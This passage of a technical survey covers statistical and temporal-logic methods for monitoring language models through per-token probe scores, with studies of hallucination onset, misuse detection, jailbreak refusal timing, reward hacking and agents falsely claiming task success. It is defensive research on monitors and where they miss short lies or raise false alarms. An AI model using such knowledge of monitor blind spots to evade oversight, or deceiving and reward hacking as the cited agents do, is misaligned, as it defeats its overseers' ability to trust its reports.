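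In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that sequential alarms should become a standard tool for monitoring deployed models. Xie treats the alarm as a stopping time, meaning that whether it goes off at time t depends only on the data up to t. When the data are dependent, a monitor should look for a change in the distribution of the next score given the past, because the unconditional distribution may vary even in a healthy system.

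Xie's unit of observation is a completed interaction, including the user's feedback, rather than a token. A monitor could track the rate of hallucinations or refusals across thousands of conversations. Xie also recommends basing such tests on the observable record and using internal states only as an optional refinement, because internal states differ between models and are often inaccessible. An honesty probe depends entirely on internal states, so its threshold would need recalibrating for every model.

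### How fast can a monitor detect the onset of a hallucination?

The most thorough study of detection delay within a response, *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026), is about hallucination rather than honesty. It treats the first hallucinated token as a change point, meaning that token features follow one distribution before it and another from that token on. The detector sees only the tokens generated so far and should raise an alarm as soon as possible after the change.

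The data come from RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which people marked the hallucinated passages. The test set has 2,700 responses, of which 943 contain a hallucination. In the training data, a faithful token had a 0.44% chance of being followed by a hallucinated one, and a hallucinated token had a 90.7% chance of being followed by another. Hallucinations therefore lasted about 11 tokens on average. Letting these probabilities also depend on earlier tokens improved the fit by less than 0.35% for each token added.

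A theorem by the statistician Gary Lorden limits how fast any detector can be. If γ is the mean number of tokens between false alarms, then for large γ

average delay ≥ ln γ / D

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence an average token provides after the change. Itkin estimated D at 3.5. For γ = 100 the limit is 4.6/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. Another way of estimating D gave 1.6 tokens. The calculation treats successive tokens as independent given their state, which they are not, so the true limit is probably higher.

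CUSUM reaches Lorden's limit when it adds up the logarithm of how much more probable a token's features are after the change than before it. Nobody knows these probabilities for real text, so Itkin trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from token to token, to output the probability that each token is hallucinated. The learned CUSUM adds up the log-odds of that probability, minus a reference level halfway between the averages for faithful and hallucinated tokens. The network's 33 input features per token include text statistics, the generating model's token probabilities and signals from a model that checks logical entailment, but not hidden states.

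The raw value w·h + b of a logistic regression honesty probe is already a log-odds, so adding up raw values would be closer to the theory than adding up scores between 0 and 1. However, a single extreme token could then trigger the alarm.

Itkin adjusted every detector to one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens and measured the delay on the hallucinations it caught:

| Detector | Delay in tokens | Share of onsets caught |
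|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, each token separately | 30.8 | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees, each token separately | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network trained on shuffled tokens, with CUSUM | 15.6 | 21% |
| Recurrent network, simple threshold | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network, with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

A CUSUM that assumed normally distributed features took about 41 tokens to detect the change, because its increments were wrong. Accumulating evidence therefore helps only if each token's score is informative.

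Itkin broke down the improvement from 30.8 to 11.5 tokens. Replacing the logistic regression with decision trees cut 12.9 tokens, adding CUSUM to the trees cut another 4.5, and the network's use of context cut 1.9, which is within the noise. Scoring individual tokens better therefore produced about three times as large a reduction as accumulating the scores with CUSUM.

These averages understate the delay because they include only the onsets that a detector caught, and the fastest detector caught just 24%. When Itkin counted each miss as the number of tokens left in the response, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Even a delay of 11.5 tokens is about as long as the average hallucination, so the alarm would often come as the false passage ends. The paper says every detector caught under a third of the onsets, but its table gives 40% for the decision trees.

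The allowed false-alarm rate is also high for responses this short. They average about 120 tokens, so one false alarm per 100 tokens means more than one in a typical clean response. An alarm before the onset counts as a miss, which probably explains part of the low catch rate. This would also explain why the learned CUSUM caught more onsets (32%) when Itkin allowed only one false alarm per 200 tokens.

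The learned CUSUM was still about nine times slower than the theoretical limit. Itkin traces most of the gap to the score, which provides only 0.78 of the 3.5 units of evidence per token that the features seem to contain. That alone would predict a delay of 5.9 tokens, about half the 11.5 observed. The remaining factor of two is related to autocorrelation. On faithful text, neighbouring values of the learned score had a correlation of 0.94. The standard correction for this predicts a delay of 126 tokens, which is far too long because the correction describes long-run behaviour and the alarms come too early for it to apply.

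Neither adding features from repeated sampling nor changing the training objective reduced the delay. One reason is that the features of hallucinated and faithful tokens differed more in their spread than in their average, and this kind of CUSUM responds only to changes in the average. It would also miss an honesty score becoming more erratic without rising. Itkin suggests that probes on a model's internal states might provide features with a clearer shift in the average, but did not test any.

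### Has anyone tested honesty scores for a trend?

No published study appears to apply a Mann-Kendall test, a slope test or CUSUM to the token scores of an honesty probe. Nobody has reported how strongly such scores are autocorrelated during honest generation either, although every threshold discussed above depends on it.

The closest result concerns the text of the reasoning. Yuan and colleagues called a reasoning trace linear if it leans towards its final decision from the start and never reverses. They gave Gemini 3 Flash pairs of traces, one leading to an honest recommendation and one to a deceptive one, and asked which was more linear. It picked the honest trace 68% of the time. They say that honest reasoning often starts with a weak preference for honesty that steadily strengthens, while deceptive reasoning may start with a cautious stance and then has to reverse it.

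If a probe's score followed the same pattern, it would fall gradually in honest responses and shift upwards partway through deceptive ones, and a CUSUM could detect that shift. But Gemini judged pairs of finished texts, and a model can write a smooth argument while its internal score jumps, or the reverse.

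## How are temporal rules over per-token signals written?

A temporal rule is an explicit condition on the order, duration or co-occurrence of signals over several tokens. A sliding window or CUSUM instead turns the trajectory into one running number and compares it with a threshold. A temporal rule could, for example, raise an alarm when the honesty probe's score stays high for three tokens, or when it is high while the model claims to have finished a task. Such rules are easy to read and edit, and after an alarm a reviewer can look up which tokens satisfied the rule.

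### Counting consecutive readings

The simplest temporal rule is a persistence rule, which raises an alarm after k consecutive readings above a threshold. TrajGuard's trigger uses this rule with k = 3. With the same k and a threshold of 0.5 on the raw scores, series A never triggers the alarm, B triggers it at token 10, and C at token 8.

Requiring several high readings in a row prevents fewer false alarms when neighbouring readings are similar, as they usually are. Suppose 1% of the readings in honest text exceed the threshold. If readings were independent, the probability that three in a row exceed it would be 0.01³, or one in a million. If each high reading instead has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the probability is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64%, which is 6,400 times higher.

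The difference is just as large over a whole response of 100 honest tokens:

| Chance of a false alarm in 100 tokens | Independent readings | 80% chance that a high reading continues |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm after 1 high reading | 63% | 19% |
| Alarm after 3 in a row | 0.01% | 12% |

Suppose a probe wrongly flags 1% of honest tokens. If its readings were independent, requiring three flags in a row would reduce the probability of a false alarm at a given token to one in a million. But if each false flag has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the rule removes only about a third of the false alarms, and reaching one in a million would take 43 consecutive flags, far longer than many lies. The 80% is an assumption, but strong dependence is plausible because neighbouring values of Itkin's learned hallucination score had a correlation of 0.94 on faithful text.

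A persistence rule can also miss real changes, because one low reading resets the count. Suppose a lie lasts four tokens and each has an independent 90% chance of a high reading. Requiring three high readings in a row detects the lie 80% of the time. Requiring any three of the last four raises that to 95%, but makes false alarms about four times as likely at any given token if honest readings are independent. CUSUM also tolerates a dip, because a low reading reduces the sum but doesn't necessarily return it to zero.

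### GAVEL: rules over named elements

A persistence rule needs only one signal, but *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) combines 23, called cognitive elements, to detect misuse such as phishing and romance scams. Some are instructions to the user, such as "Click/Enter", and others are tasks, behaviours or topics, such as "Create Content", "Threaten" and "Taxation". The approach comes from cybersecurity, where organisations share readable rules for recognising attacks.

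To train the detector, Rozenfeld and colleagues collected about 300 short example texts for each element. They told the model to think about the element while revising each text, and recorded its internal activity as it generated the revision. They used the outputs of the attention layers because these worked better than the other activations they tried. A small recurrent network learned to give each token a separate probability for every element, so it can detect several elements at once. The network reads five-token segments, so its output for a single token can depend on several tokens.

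During generation, the system keeps a window of the last N tokens and a presence vector with one entry per element. The entry for element c at token t is

pₜ(c) = 1 if c appeared at any token in the window, and 0 otherwise

Each rule combines these entries with AND, OR and NOT. The rule for phishing is

Create Content AND (Click/Enter OR Provide/Give OR Personal Information)

Suppose the detector finds Create Content only at token 10 and Click/Enter only at token 40. If the window spans the whole conversation, both entries are 1 at token 40 and the rule triggers an alarm. With a 20-token window, Create Content leaves the window at token 30, so the rule never triggers an alarm.

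A graded version replaces the yes-or-no answer with the geometric mean of the required elements' probabilities. Two elements at 0.9 score 0.9, while elements at 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.3. An ordinary average would give 0.5 in the second case, so the geometric mean penalises a missing element more heavily.

### How well GAVEL works

The tests cover nine kinds of misuse, none of which is dishonesty by the model about its own beliefs. For each one, Rozenfeld and colleagues generated 150 harmful conversations, setting aside 50 for calibration, and 500 harmless ones on related topics. The results on Mistral-7B were:

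| Method | Average AUROC | Average balanced accuracy | Average false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | Below 1% |
| Activation classifier trained on whole misuse categories | 0.97 | 0.92 | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4, which reads only the text | 0.87 | 0.93 | 3% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful conversations flagged and the share of harmless ones not flagged. The activation classifier is the most informative comparison because it also uses the model's internal activity. Its AUROC is almost as high, so the main benefit of splitting misuse into elements seems to be fewer false alarms.

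GAVEL's false-positive rate was higher in some other tests. On two existing collections of ordinary conversations, it was 8.8% (UltraChat) and 0.8% (DialogSum). For e-commerce scams, the paper reports 0% in the main comparison, 4% in a comparison with GPT-4 and 14% in a test of which activations to read. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the test conversations, which probably makes the task easier than detecting real misuse.

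In another test, which is closer to honesty, a model slips self-promotion into medical advice, and GAVEL checks for the elements "Build Trust" and healthcare together. It caught 73% of these cases, compared with 24% for GPT-4 reading the text. The rule doesn't check whether the model believes what it asserts, so an assistant that builds rapport while giving sound medical advice could also satisfy it.

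### Co-occurrence without order or duration

A single token is enough for an element to count as present, and Rozenfeld and colleagues usually let the window span the whole conversation. With that window, the presence vector is each element's cumulative maximum, reduced to yes or no. The rules can therefore detect that elements occurred in the same conversation, but not how long each lasted or which came first.

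If the two elements in the phishing example were swapped, the same alarm would trigger at the same token. An assistant that drafts a newsletter and, ten turns later, tells the user to click "Save" would also satisfy the rule. This may partly explain the false alarms on UltraChat, though the paper does not test it.

A long window has advantages too. Rozenfeld and colleagues report that 54% of the harmful conversations GAVEL detected contained a token with several active elements. Since every rule needs at least two elements, GAVEL could detect the other 46% only by combining elements from different tokens. Once an element has appeared, later harmless text also doesn't remove it. When the researchers diluted harmful conversations with unrelated chat, GAVEL still caught 86 to 100% of them, depending on the category, while GPT-4's detection rate fell to 55% or lower in every category.

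False detections accumulate, as they do with any cumulative maximum. If each of two elements had an independent 0.1% chance of a false detection at every token, both would be falsely detected in about 1% of 100-token conversations and 40% of 1,000-token ones. A shorter window or a minimum duration for each element would reduce this problem. Rozenfeld and colleagues leave better windowing methods to future work.

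### Confirmed crossings

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule that does use duration. Its method, Temporal Logit Observability, tracks whether a model is about to refuse or comply with a harmful request. It reads the logits, the model's raw scores for possible next tokens, so it doesn't need access to hidden states. At each step it averages the highest logits among tokens from phrases such as "Sure" and "Step 1", then subtracts the same average for phrases such as "Sorry" and "I cannot". A negative margin means the refusal tokens score higher.

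The crossing time is the first generated token at which the margin is negative. A confirmed crossing requires n negative margins in a row:

crossing time = the first t at which the margins at t, t + 1, …, t + n − 1 are all negative

The recorded time is the start of the run, so a live monitor can confirm the crossing only n − 1 tokens later. If no such run occurs, the response has no confirmed crossing.

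Park and colleagues tested how well the crossing time separates successful jailbreaks from failed ones in 720 attempts on four models. Failed attempts usually crossed early, while successful ones crossed late or never.

| Negative margins required | AUROC | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.784 | 0.796 |
| 2 | 0.791 | 0.830 |
| 3 | 0.770 | 0.440 |

Cohen's d is the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. Requiring two margins instead of one improved the AUROC by 0.007, which is small compared with the 95% confidence interval for one margin (0.750 to 0.816). Requiring three made both the AUROC and Cohen's d worse. Park and colleagues attribute this to short or fluctuating responses, which then often have no confirmed crossing.

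The best value of n also varied by attack. On Llama, using three margins instead of one raised the AUROC for role-play attacks from 0.799 to 0.836 but lowered it for adversarial suffixes from 0.987 to 0.925. The drop is uncertain because only five suffix attacks on Llama succeeded.

Park and colleagues also built a rule that stops a response if no crossing has occurred in the first five tokens. A crossing is a reassuring sign here, and the rule uses n = 1, so a single negative margin lets the response continue. Requiring more than one negative margin would stop more responses. When a rule instead stops responses because an honesty probe's scores are high, requiring confirmation has the usual effect of letting more responses through.

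The stopping rule reduced successful attacks from 39.6% to 13.1%. The reduction came entirely from two of the three kinds of attack. Success rates for the third, which manipulates the model over several turns, didn't change on any of the four models. The rule never stopped plain harmless requests, but it stopped 46.0% of harmless requests written in the format of an attack. A variant that also required a warning sign before the first token reduced this to 12.6%. These results concern refusal of harmful requests, and a model can be honest whether it refuses or complies.

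### When does a state begin?

A persistence rule can also establish which of two states began first. Ding, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail*, do this for reasoning errors and hallucinations. The researchers trained probes for seven states, including retrieving knowledge, composing evidence, committing to an answer and verifying it. The onset of a state is the first t at which

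sₜ ≥ θ and sₜ₊₁ ≥ θ

where s is the probe's score for that state and θ is its threshold. Requiring two readings is meant to suppress brief spikes.

A one-token spike can reverse the apparent order of two events if a single reading above threshold counts as the start of an event. Suppose the score for answer commitment exceeds its threshold at token 3 alone and then from token 9 on, while the average score for supporting evidence exceeds its threshold from token 5 on. Under a single-reading rule, the model appears to commit to an answer before it has support. If the rule instead requires two consecutive readings above threshold, support begins at token 5 and commitment at token 9.

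Persistence rules help less when spikes tend to last. If each accidental high reading had an 80% chance of continuing to the next reading, the two-reading rule would remove only one false onset in five.

Ding and colleagues use the order of onsets as one of five components in a score for disordered reasoning. The others measure early commitment, frequent switching between states, late verification and weak verification. In four Qwen2.5 models, the combined score was higher for hallucinated responses than for correct ones. The most consistent difference was in the ratio of verification to commitment, which was 4.17 in correct responses and 1.07 in hallucinated ones. Timing differences varied by model. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the two-reading rule, which Ding and colleagues apply only to finished responses.

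An honesty monitor could compare onsets, the tokens where signals start, to check whether the dishonesty score rose before or after the model began its final answer. But an error of a few tokens in one onset could reverse the apparent order, so onsets that are close together provide little evidence about which came first.

### Past-time temporal logic

Temporal logic is a general notation for rules about order and duration. It combines statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the score is above 0.5", using AND, OR, NOT and operators for time. The past-time version refers only to the present and the past, so a live monitor can evaluate its rules at every token.

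| Operator | True at token t when | How to update it |
|---|---|---|
| previously P | P was true at token t − 1 | Use the stored value of P |
| always so far P | P has been true at every token up to t | P is true now and the operator was true at t − 1 |
| P since Q | Q was true at some token up to t, and P has been true at every token after it | Q is true now, or P is true now and the operator was true at t − 1 |

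At the first token, "previously P" is false, "always so far P" equals P, and "P since Q" equals Q. After that, each operator needs only one stored yes-or-no value, however long the response is. A fourth operator, "once P", means that P has been true at some token so far.

The earlier rules are easy to write in this notation. Three high readings in a row become

high AND previously high AND previously previously high

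Park and colleagues' stopping rule checks at token 5 whether "always so far, the margin has not been negative" is true. If the window spans the whole conversation, GAVEL's phishing rule begins "once Create Content AND …". Adding the operator "previously" lets the rule specify order. "Once (Click/Enter AND previously once Create Content)" is true only if a Click/Enter token came after a Create Content token.

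"Always so far" is useful for strict requirements, but a single violation makes it false for the rest of the response. In series A, "always so far, the score is at most 0.5" becomes false at the spike, while "always so far, no three high readings in a row" remains true.

### A rule about recovery

A temporal rule can allow a brief rise in an honesty monitor's score but not a lasting one. For example, it could require that once the score has been high for three tokens, it must fall within the next ten. This rule refers to future tokens, so a live monitor has to check past tokens instead. The rule is broken if the third high score in a row came ten tokens ago and the score has not fallen since.

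Let "high" mean a score above 0.5 and "recovered" mean a score below 0.4. The monitor raises an alarm at token t if

- the scores at tokens t − 12, t − 11 and t − 10 were all high, and
- none of the ten scores from token t − 9 to token t has recovered.

In temporal logic, the first condition is ten "previously" operators followed by the formula for three high readings. The second requires a chain of ten statements. Series A never triggers the alarm. If series B and C stay high after token 12, B triggers it at token 20 and C at token 18.

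Because recovery has a separate, lower threshold, three readings of 0.6 followed by ten that alternate between 0.45 and 0.55 trigger the alarm. If any score of 0.5 or lower counted as a recovery, the rule would be equivalent to requiring 13 high readings in a row, which a simple counter could check.

The rule can't raise an alarm until 12 tokens after the first high reading, which is too late for a lie only a few tokens long.

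### A rule about unreported failure

The "since" operator is more useful when a later event can cancel an earlier one. Consider an agent whose tool fails, as happened in Li and colleagues' tests. If the agent retries successfully, it can honestly report success. If it doesn't, the same report may be a lie. A monitor could raise an alarm when

claims success AND high AND (no attempt worked since an attempt failed)

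where "high" again refers to the honesty probe's score. The tool's log supplies the failures and successes, and a classifier would have to recognise the claim. The table compares this rule with a GAVEL-style rule that checks only whether a failure, a claim of success and a high score all occurred in the conversation. It assumes that the score is high at the claim in every case.

| Order of events | Presence rule | Rule with "since" |
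|---|---|---|
| Failed, claimed success | Alarm | Alarm |
| Failed, worked, claimed success | Alarm | No alarm |
| Failed, worked, failed again, claimed success | Alarm | Alarm |
| Claimed success, then failed on a later task | Alarm | No alarm |

Adding "and no attempt ever worked" to the presence rule would fix the second case but miss the third, because the earlier success would count as if it had come after the last failure.

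Without the probe, the rule would flag honest misreadings of the log as well as lies, so it can tell them apart only as well as the probe does.

The operator's long memory can also preserve mistakes. If the monitor wrongly records a successful attempt after the failure, it won't raise an alarm until another attempt fails, so one misread token can make it miss a lie hundreds of tokens later. Requiring several readings for signals that come from a classifier would help, but correlation between readings limits the benefit here too.

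### What the logic can't express

Temporal logic has no operator for counting or averaging. It can express "three of the last four readings were high" by listing the four possible sets of three, but "20 of the last 100" would require listing about 5 × 10²⁰ sets. No single formula can express "more than a fifth of all readings so far were high" for responses of every length, because the monitor would need a count that can keep growing, and the logic allows only a fixed number of yes-or-no values.

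Each statement in a temporal rule is either true or false, so with a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.51 counts the same as 0.99. A monitor can calculate a window mean, a rate or a CUSUM separately and give the logic a statement such as "the mean is above 0.5". The rule can then combine that statement with events in the text, but it inherits the statistic's delay and false alarms.

### Applying temporal logic to language models

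*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safety rules for agents. It defines a safety property as a temporal logic formula over an agent's actions and the states in which it takes them. For example, the rule that authentication must come before data access can be written in past-time form as "always so far, if the agent accesses data, then it has once authenticated". Whether an agent has accessed data is usually clear from its log, whereas a probe's readings are noisy and only loosely related to lying.

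GAVEL applies rules to activations, but its rules have no operators for order. Dantas and colleagues' definition uses such operators on actions and states. Neither work tests an order or duration rule on activations. Such a test would have to show how the rule behaves when the probe is wrong, because writing the rule as a formula can guarantee that the monitor follows it, but not that a high probe score indicates dishonesty.

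A similar gap exists in automated fact-checking, which targets truthfulness. In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) review 121 works and find that techniques for verifying the checking system itself, including monitoring it while it runs, come mostly from other fields and are rarely used in real fact-checkers.

Temporal rules are also hard to write correctly. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the intended meaning. People make such errors too. The readable version of GAVEL's phishing rule lists "grant", but the formula beside it uses the element for providing information, although the vocabulary has a separate element for granting access. A monitor could apply either version correctly and still enforce a condition the rule's author didn't intend.

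## What does the shape of the whole trajectory add?

A window mean, a CUSUM and a temporal rule each detect a pattern chosen in advance. Another approach is to describe the whole trajectory with dozens of numbers, such as its slope and final value, and let a second classifier learn which of them matter. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tried this for harmful responses and mathematical errors. They leave deception to future work, so none of their results are about honesty.

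### From hidden states to a second classifier

The trajectories come from the max-pooling probe, which did better than single-token readings in the same study. It reads 12 to 14 layers of a reasoning model and computes, at each layer,

uₜ = max(φ(h₁), …, φ(hₜ)), zₜ = w·uₜ + b

Here φ is a small neural network, and max works on each coordinate separately. The score sₜ is the sigmoid of a weighted sum of the layers' values zₜ.

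The probe learns from existing labeled texts in a fixed template. The second classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs are features of the score curves recorded while the models processed a prompt and reasoned about it, and it learns to predict whether each model's final response was harmful. The baseline is the "static probe", which is the last score on the same curve.

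### Six groups of features

Chrabąszcz and colleagues calculate 55 features, some for the prompt and some for the reasoning:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Overall statistics | Mean, maximum, variance, terminal value, slope |
| Shape and trend | Curvature, largest fall from a peak, variance of the changes between tokens |
| Thirds | Mean of each third, differences between successive thirds |
| Boundary | Jump from the last prompt token to the first reasoning token |
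| Persistence and oscillation | Dwell time, longest run above 0.7 or 0.9, mean-crossing rate |
| Landmarks | Position of the highest score, ratio of the reasoning mean to the prompt mean |

The terminal value is the last score, and the slope is the least-squares slope over all the scores. Dwell time is the share of tokens that score above 0.7, and the mean-crossing rate is the share of steps on which the score passes from one side of the trajectory's own mean to the other. For the three invented series, and for series B in reverse, they are:

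| Series | Mean | Terminal value | Slope per token | Dwell time | Mean-crossing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (spike) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.007 | 8% | 100% |
| B (step) | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.063 | 25% | 9% |
| B reversed | 0.46 | 0.20 | −0.063 | 25% | 9% |
| C (ramp) | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.075 | 42% | 9% |

The terminal value and the slope distinguish B from its reverse, which the mean can't do. Dwell time can't either, because it counts high scores wherever they occur. All 55 numbers describe a trajectory, but quite a few of them, including the mean, maximum, variance and dwell time, would stay the same if the token scores were shuffled.

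The mean-crossing rate depends on the order of the scores but not on the size of each crossing. Series A crosses its mean of 0.29 at every step only because its ordinary scores, 0.2 and 0.3, lie on either side of it.

Some of these features also require a finished trajectory. A live monitor can't determine where the last third of the reasoning begins, so it would have to treat the latest token as the end and recalculate as the text grew.

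### Results for harmful responses

Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained probes on four safety datasets and tested each on all four, for seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. That makes 112 combinations:

| AUROC of static probe | Combinations | Average gain from trajectory features | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 34 | 21.7 points | 30 | 0 |
| 70 to 80% | 29 | 6.8 points | 22 | 0 |
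| 80% or more | 49 | 0.0 points | 17 | 14 |

The trajectory classifier's gain averages 8.4 points over all 112 combinations. The headline gain of 21.7 points applies only to the weakest probes, where the trajectory classifier did better every time.

This pattern partly follows from how the gain is calculated, which is the trajectory classifier's score minus the static probe's. When both were trained and tested on WildGuardMix, the trajectory classifier scored between 94.8% and 97.6% for every model, while the static probe scored between 81.7% and 96.0%. Because the trajectory classifier's score hardly varies, the gain has to be largest where the static probe's score is low.

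One of the weakest probes, trained on WildGuardMix for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, had an AUROC of 30.7% on another dataset, Aegis, so it usually ranked harmless responses as more harmful than harmful ones. Reversing this static score would give 69.3% without using the trajectory. The trajectory classifier reached 80.2%. It probably did more than learn the reversal, because it was trained on WildGuardMix, where the static score usually ranked harmful responses higher.

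### Is the gain due to temporal order?

The trajectory classifier has other advantages over the static probe besides order. It combines many features, and it has seen how the models really responded, whereas the probe has seen only labelled texts in a template. It can also learn from the kind of data it will face. Keeping the probe trained on WildGuardMix and changing only the second classifier's training data gives these AUROCs, averaged over the seven models:

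| Test set | Static probe | Classifier trained on WildGuardMix | Classifier trained on Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 65.9% | 81.6% | 89.7% |
| WildGuardMix | 91.8% | 96.4% | 91.8% |

On Aegis, about a third of the total 23.8-point gain came from training the classifier on Aegis. Most of the rest came from the two Gemma models, whose static probes were very poor. Excluding those two models, the classifier trained on WildGuardMix added 4.7 points on Aegis, and retraining it on Aegis added another 7.2. The classifier trained on Aegis gave no average gain on WildGuardMix and did worse than the static probe for five of the seven models.

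Labels from real responses seem to matter even more. When trained on the models' own reasoning and responses, the static probe averages 96.0% on the WildGuardMix test, almost the same as the trajectory classifier's 96.4%. Better training data could therefore explain nearly the whole gain on that test. The trajectory classifier still has a practical advantage, because fitting a random forest to existing curves takes much less compute than training a new probe.

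Simply averaging the hidden states also gives much of the improvement over a static probe. The two Gemma models gained most from trajectory features on the WildGuardMix test, rising from 86.2% and 81.7% with the static probe to 97.6% and 96.1%. A probe that averaged the hidden states, without a second classifier, reached 95.3% and 90.3%. That probe had a different design, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that trajectory features added about 2 and 6 points over a mean, rather than the 11 and 14 they added over the static probe.

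Consistent with this, the features that mattered most for harm include the terminal value, which is the same as the static score, and the ratio of the terminal value to the maximum. Using more than two groups of features didn't help further. The published tests don't include a forest restricted to features that don't depend on order, or one trained on shuffled curves, so we can't tell how much order contributes.

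The exact list of features matters less. Catch22, a public set of general time-series features, did about as well as the 55 features on WildGuardMix and slightly better on Aegis for most models. A small neural network trained directly on the curves matched the 55 features or fell slightly short.

### Results for mathematical errors

For mathematics, the probe learned from solutions with marked errors, then predicted from a model's reasoning whether the final answer would be wrong. This task tests correctness and was harder than predicting harm. Static probes scored 66 to 76% on MATH (competition problems) and 31 to 76% on GSM8K (school word problems).

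MATH has seven categories, such as algebra and geometry. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the trajectory classifier on six of them and tested it on the seventh, repeating this for each category and model. It did better than the static probe in 38 of 49 cases, and its average gain across all 49 was 6.3 points. The gains were again largest for the two Gemma models, at 16.4 and 13.7 points. The other five models gained 2.8 points on average, including the distilled Llama model, which lost 3.4. Only eight of the 49 comparisons were significant after correction for multiple tests, and seven of those came from a single Gemma model.

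The classifier transferred poorly between datasets. For the five Qwen and Llama models, training on MATH and testing on GSM8K, or the reverse, gave no improvement over the static probe, and results on GSM8K were substantially worse. The Gemma models improved on GSM8K, by 24.3 and 56.6 points. A 56.6-point gain means the static probe scored at most 43.4%, which is worse than chance.

An earlier draft of the paper reached the opposite conclusion about transfer. In that draft, the researchers cross-validated on the test data and picked the best of three classifiers for each case. A trajectory classifier for honesty would be vulnerable to the same error, because it has many features and few realistic lies to train on.

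Another experiment raises doubts about how much the curve itself contributes in mathematics. The trajectory classifier averaged 85.7% with only the first 5% of the reasoning and 84.2% with all of it, so the remaining 95% of the curve added nothing on average. For harm, however, the AUROC rose from 90.6% to 94.4%. Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that instability shows up almost immediately in mathematical reasoning.

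However, the result depends on how they cut the text. When they used the first 50 tokens of every response instead of the first 5%, the AUROC in mathematics fell to 77.7%, although 50 tokens is more than 5% of a typical response. They explain that the useful signal is in the long responses, for which 5% is well over 50 tokens. Cutting by percentage may also reveal the total length indirectly, for instance through the number of peaks, and longer responses may be wrong more often, although they removed the token count itself from the features. A live monitor can't use the first 5% of a response anyway, because the response's final length isn't known yet.

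### When the reasoning looks safe

The trajectory might be most valuable where the text is misleading. In 3 to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, a safety classifier judged the reasoning safe and the final response harmful. Chrabąszcz and colleagues collected 508 such cases and set the threshold so that 5% of safe responses triggered a false alarm. The static probe caught 38.4% of the harmful responses and the trajectory classifier caught 42.1%, a difference of 19 cases that isn't statistically significant.

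These cases are the closest to dishonesty in the study, but most may not involve it. In one, the model planned to suggest harmless prank calls and then proposed faking an emergency. It may have misjudged what was harmless without intending to mislead.

### Which features would matter for honesty?

The ten most useful features for harm and the ten most useful for mathematical error don't overlap. Those for harm mainly described where the curve ended, and those for mathematical error mainly described how erratically it moved, such as the mean-crossing rate. We therefore can't expect a classifier trained on one target to work on another, and neither list gives much reason to favour a particular feature for honesty.

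Finding the right features would require labelled trajectories of honest and dishonest responses. In the harmfulness tests, 1,700 trajectories gave an average AUROC of 77.1% on Aegis, and about 86,000 gave 81.6%. Li and colleagues trained their detector of agent deception on 1,500 runs, so a dataset of about 1,700 trajectories seems feasible.

### Late averages and slopes in agents

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, used far fewer features to predict reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a proxy while failing the intended task. In their version of ALFWorld, a text-based environment, the agent can choose an easy grader or claim that it has finished when it hasn't. A false claim of completion resembles a lie, but Wilhelm and Kao count it together with the other exploits and don't measure what the agent believes.

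The agents ran on models fine-tuned on benign examples, reward-hacking examples or mixtures of the two. At each token of the agent's reasoning, a classifier scored how closely the activations resembled those of a model fine-tuned to hack. Wilhelm and Kao summarised these scores for each step, along with the entropy of the next-token probabilities, using

- the mean and the terminal value,
- the late mean, over the last 20% of the tokens,
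- the late mean minus the early mean, and
- the slope over the last 20% of the tokens.

Series B and its reverse have the same overall mean, but the late mean tells them apart. The last 20% of 12 tokens is about two tokens, which average 0.75 in B and 0.25 in its reverse. Slopes over so few tokens are unreliable. For example, B's late slope is 0.1 per token and C's is only 0.02, even though C is the only one still climbing.

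A logistic regression then predicted whether the agent's next action would be an exploit. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing scores about 0.025, the share of positive cases. For Qwen, the reward-hack features alone improved on this by 0.109. Adding entropy increased the gain to 0.131, and adding the late-minus-early differences and late slopes left it unchanged. Those temporal features therefore contributed nothing measurable, although the other features may already have captured some timing through the late mean and the terminal value. By AUROC, the reward-hack features did better alone (0.769) than with entropy (0.744), so the benefit of entropy depends on the measure.

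Information about the situation helped more when the target was any bad action, including invalid moves. The reward-hack features alone improved on guessing by 0.020, entropy alone by 0.102, and all features plus context (such as the previous action and the step number) by 0.164. The average score could also be misleading. The Qwen model fine-tuned only on hacking had the highest average, but one fine-tuned on a mixture exploited the environment far more often. An honesty score may mislead in the same way, because a model in a deceptive state might have nothing to lie about at that moment.

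### Early and late instability

Timing had a clearer effect in a study of wrong answers. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, used no probe. They calculated instability at each token from the model's next-token probabilities:

Iₜ = Dₜ + Hₜ

Hₜ is the entropy. Dₜ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the probabilities at this token and those at the previous one. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 0.69 when they share no likely tokens. The highest Iₜ in a response predicted wrong answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 300 GSM8K problems, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.74.

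Most of this signal seems to come from entropy, which doesn't depend on order. For the same model, the divergence alone had an AUROC of about 0.52, close to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because they recorded only the 50 most likely tokens, which often left little overlap between consecutive steps.

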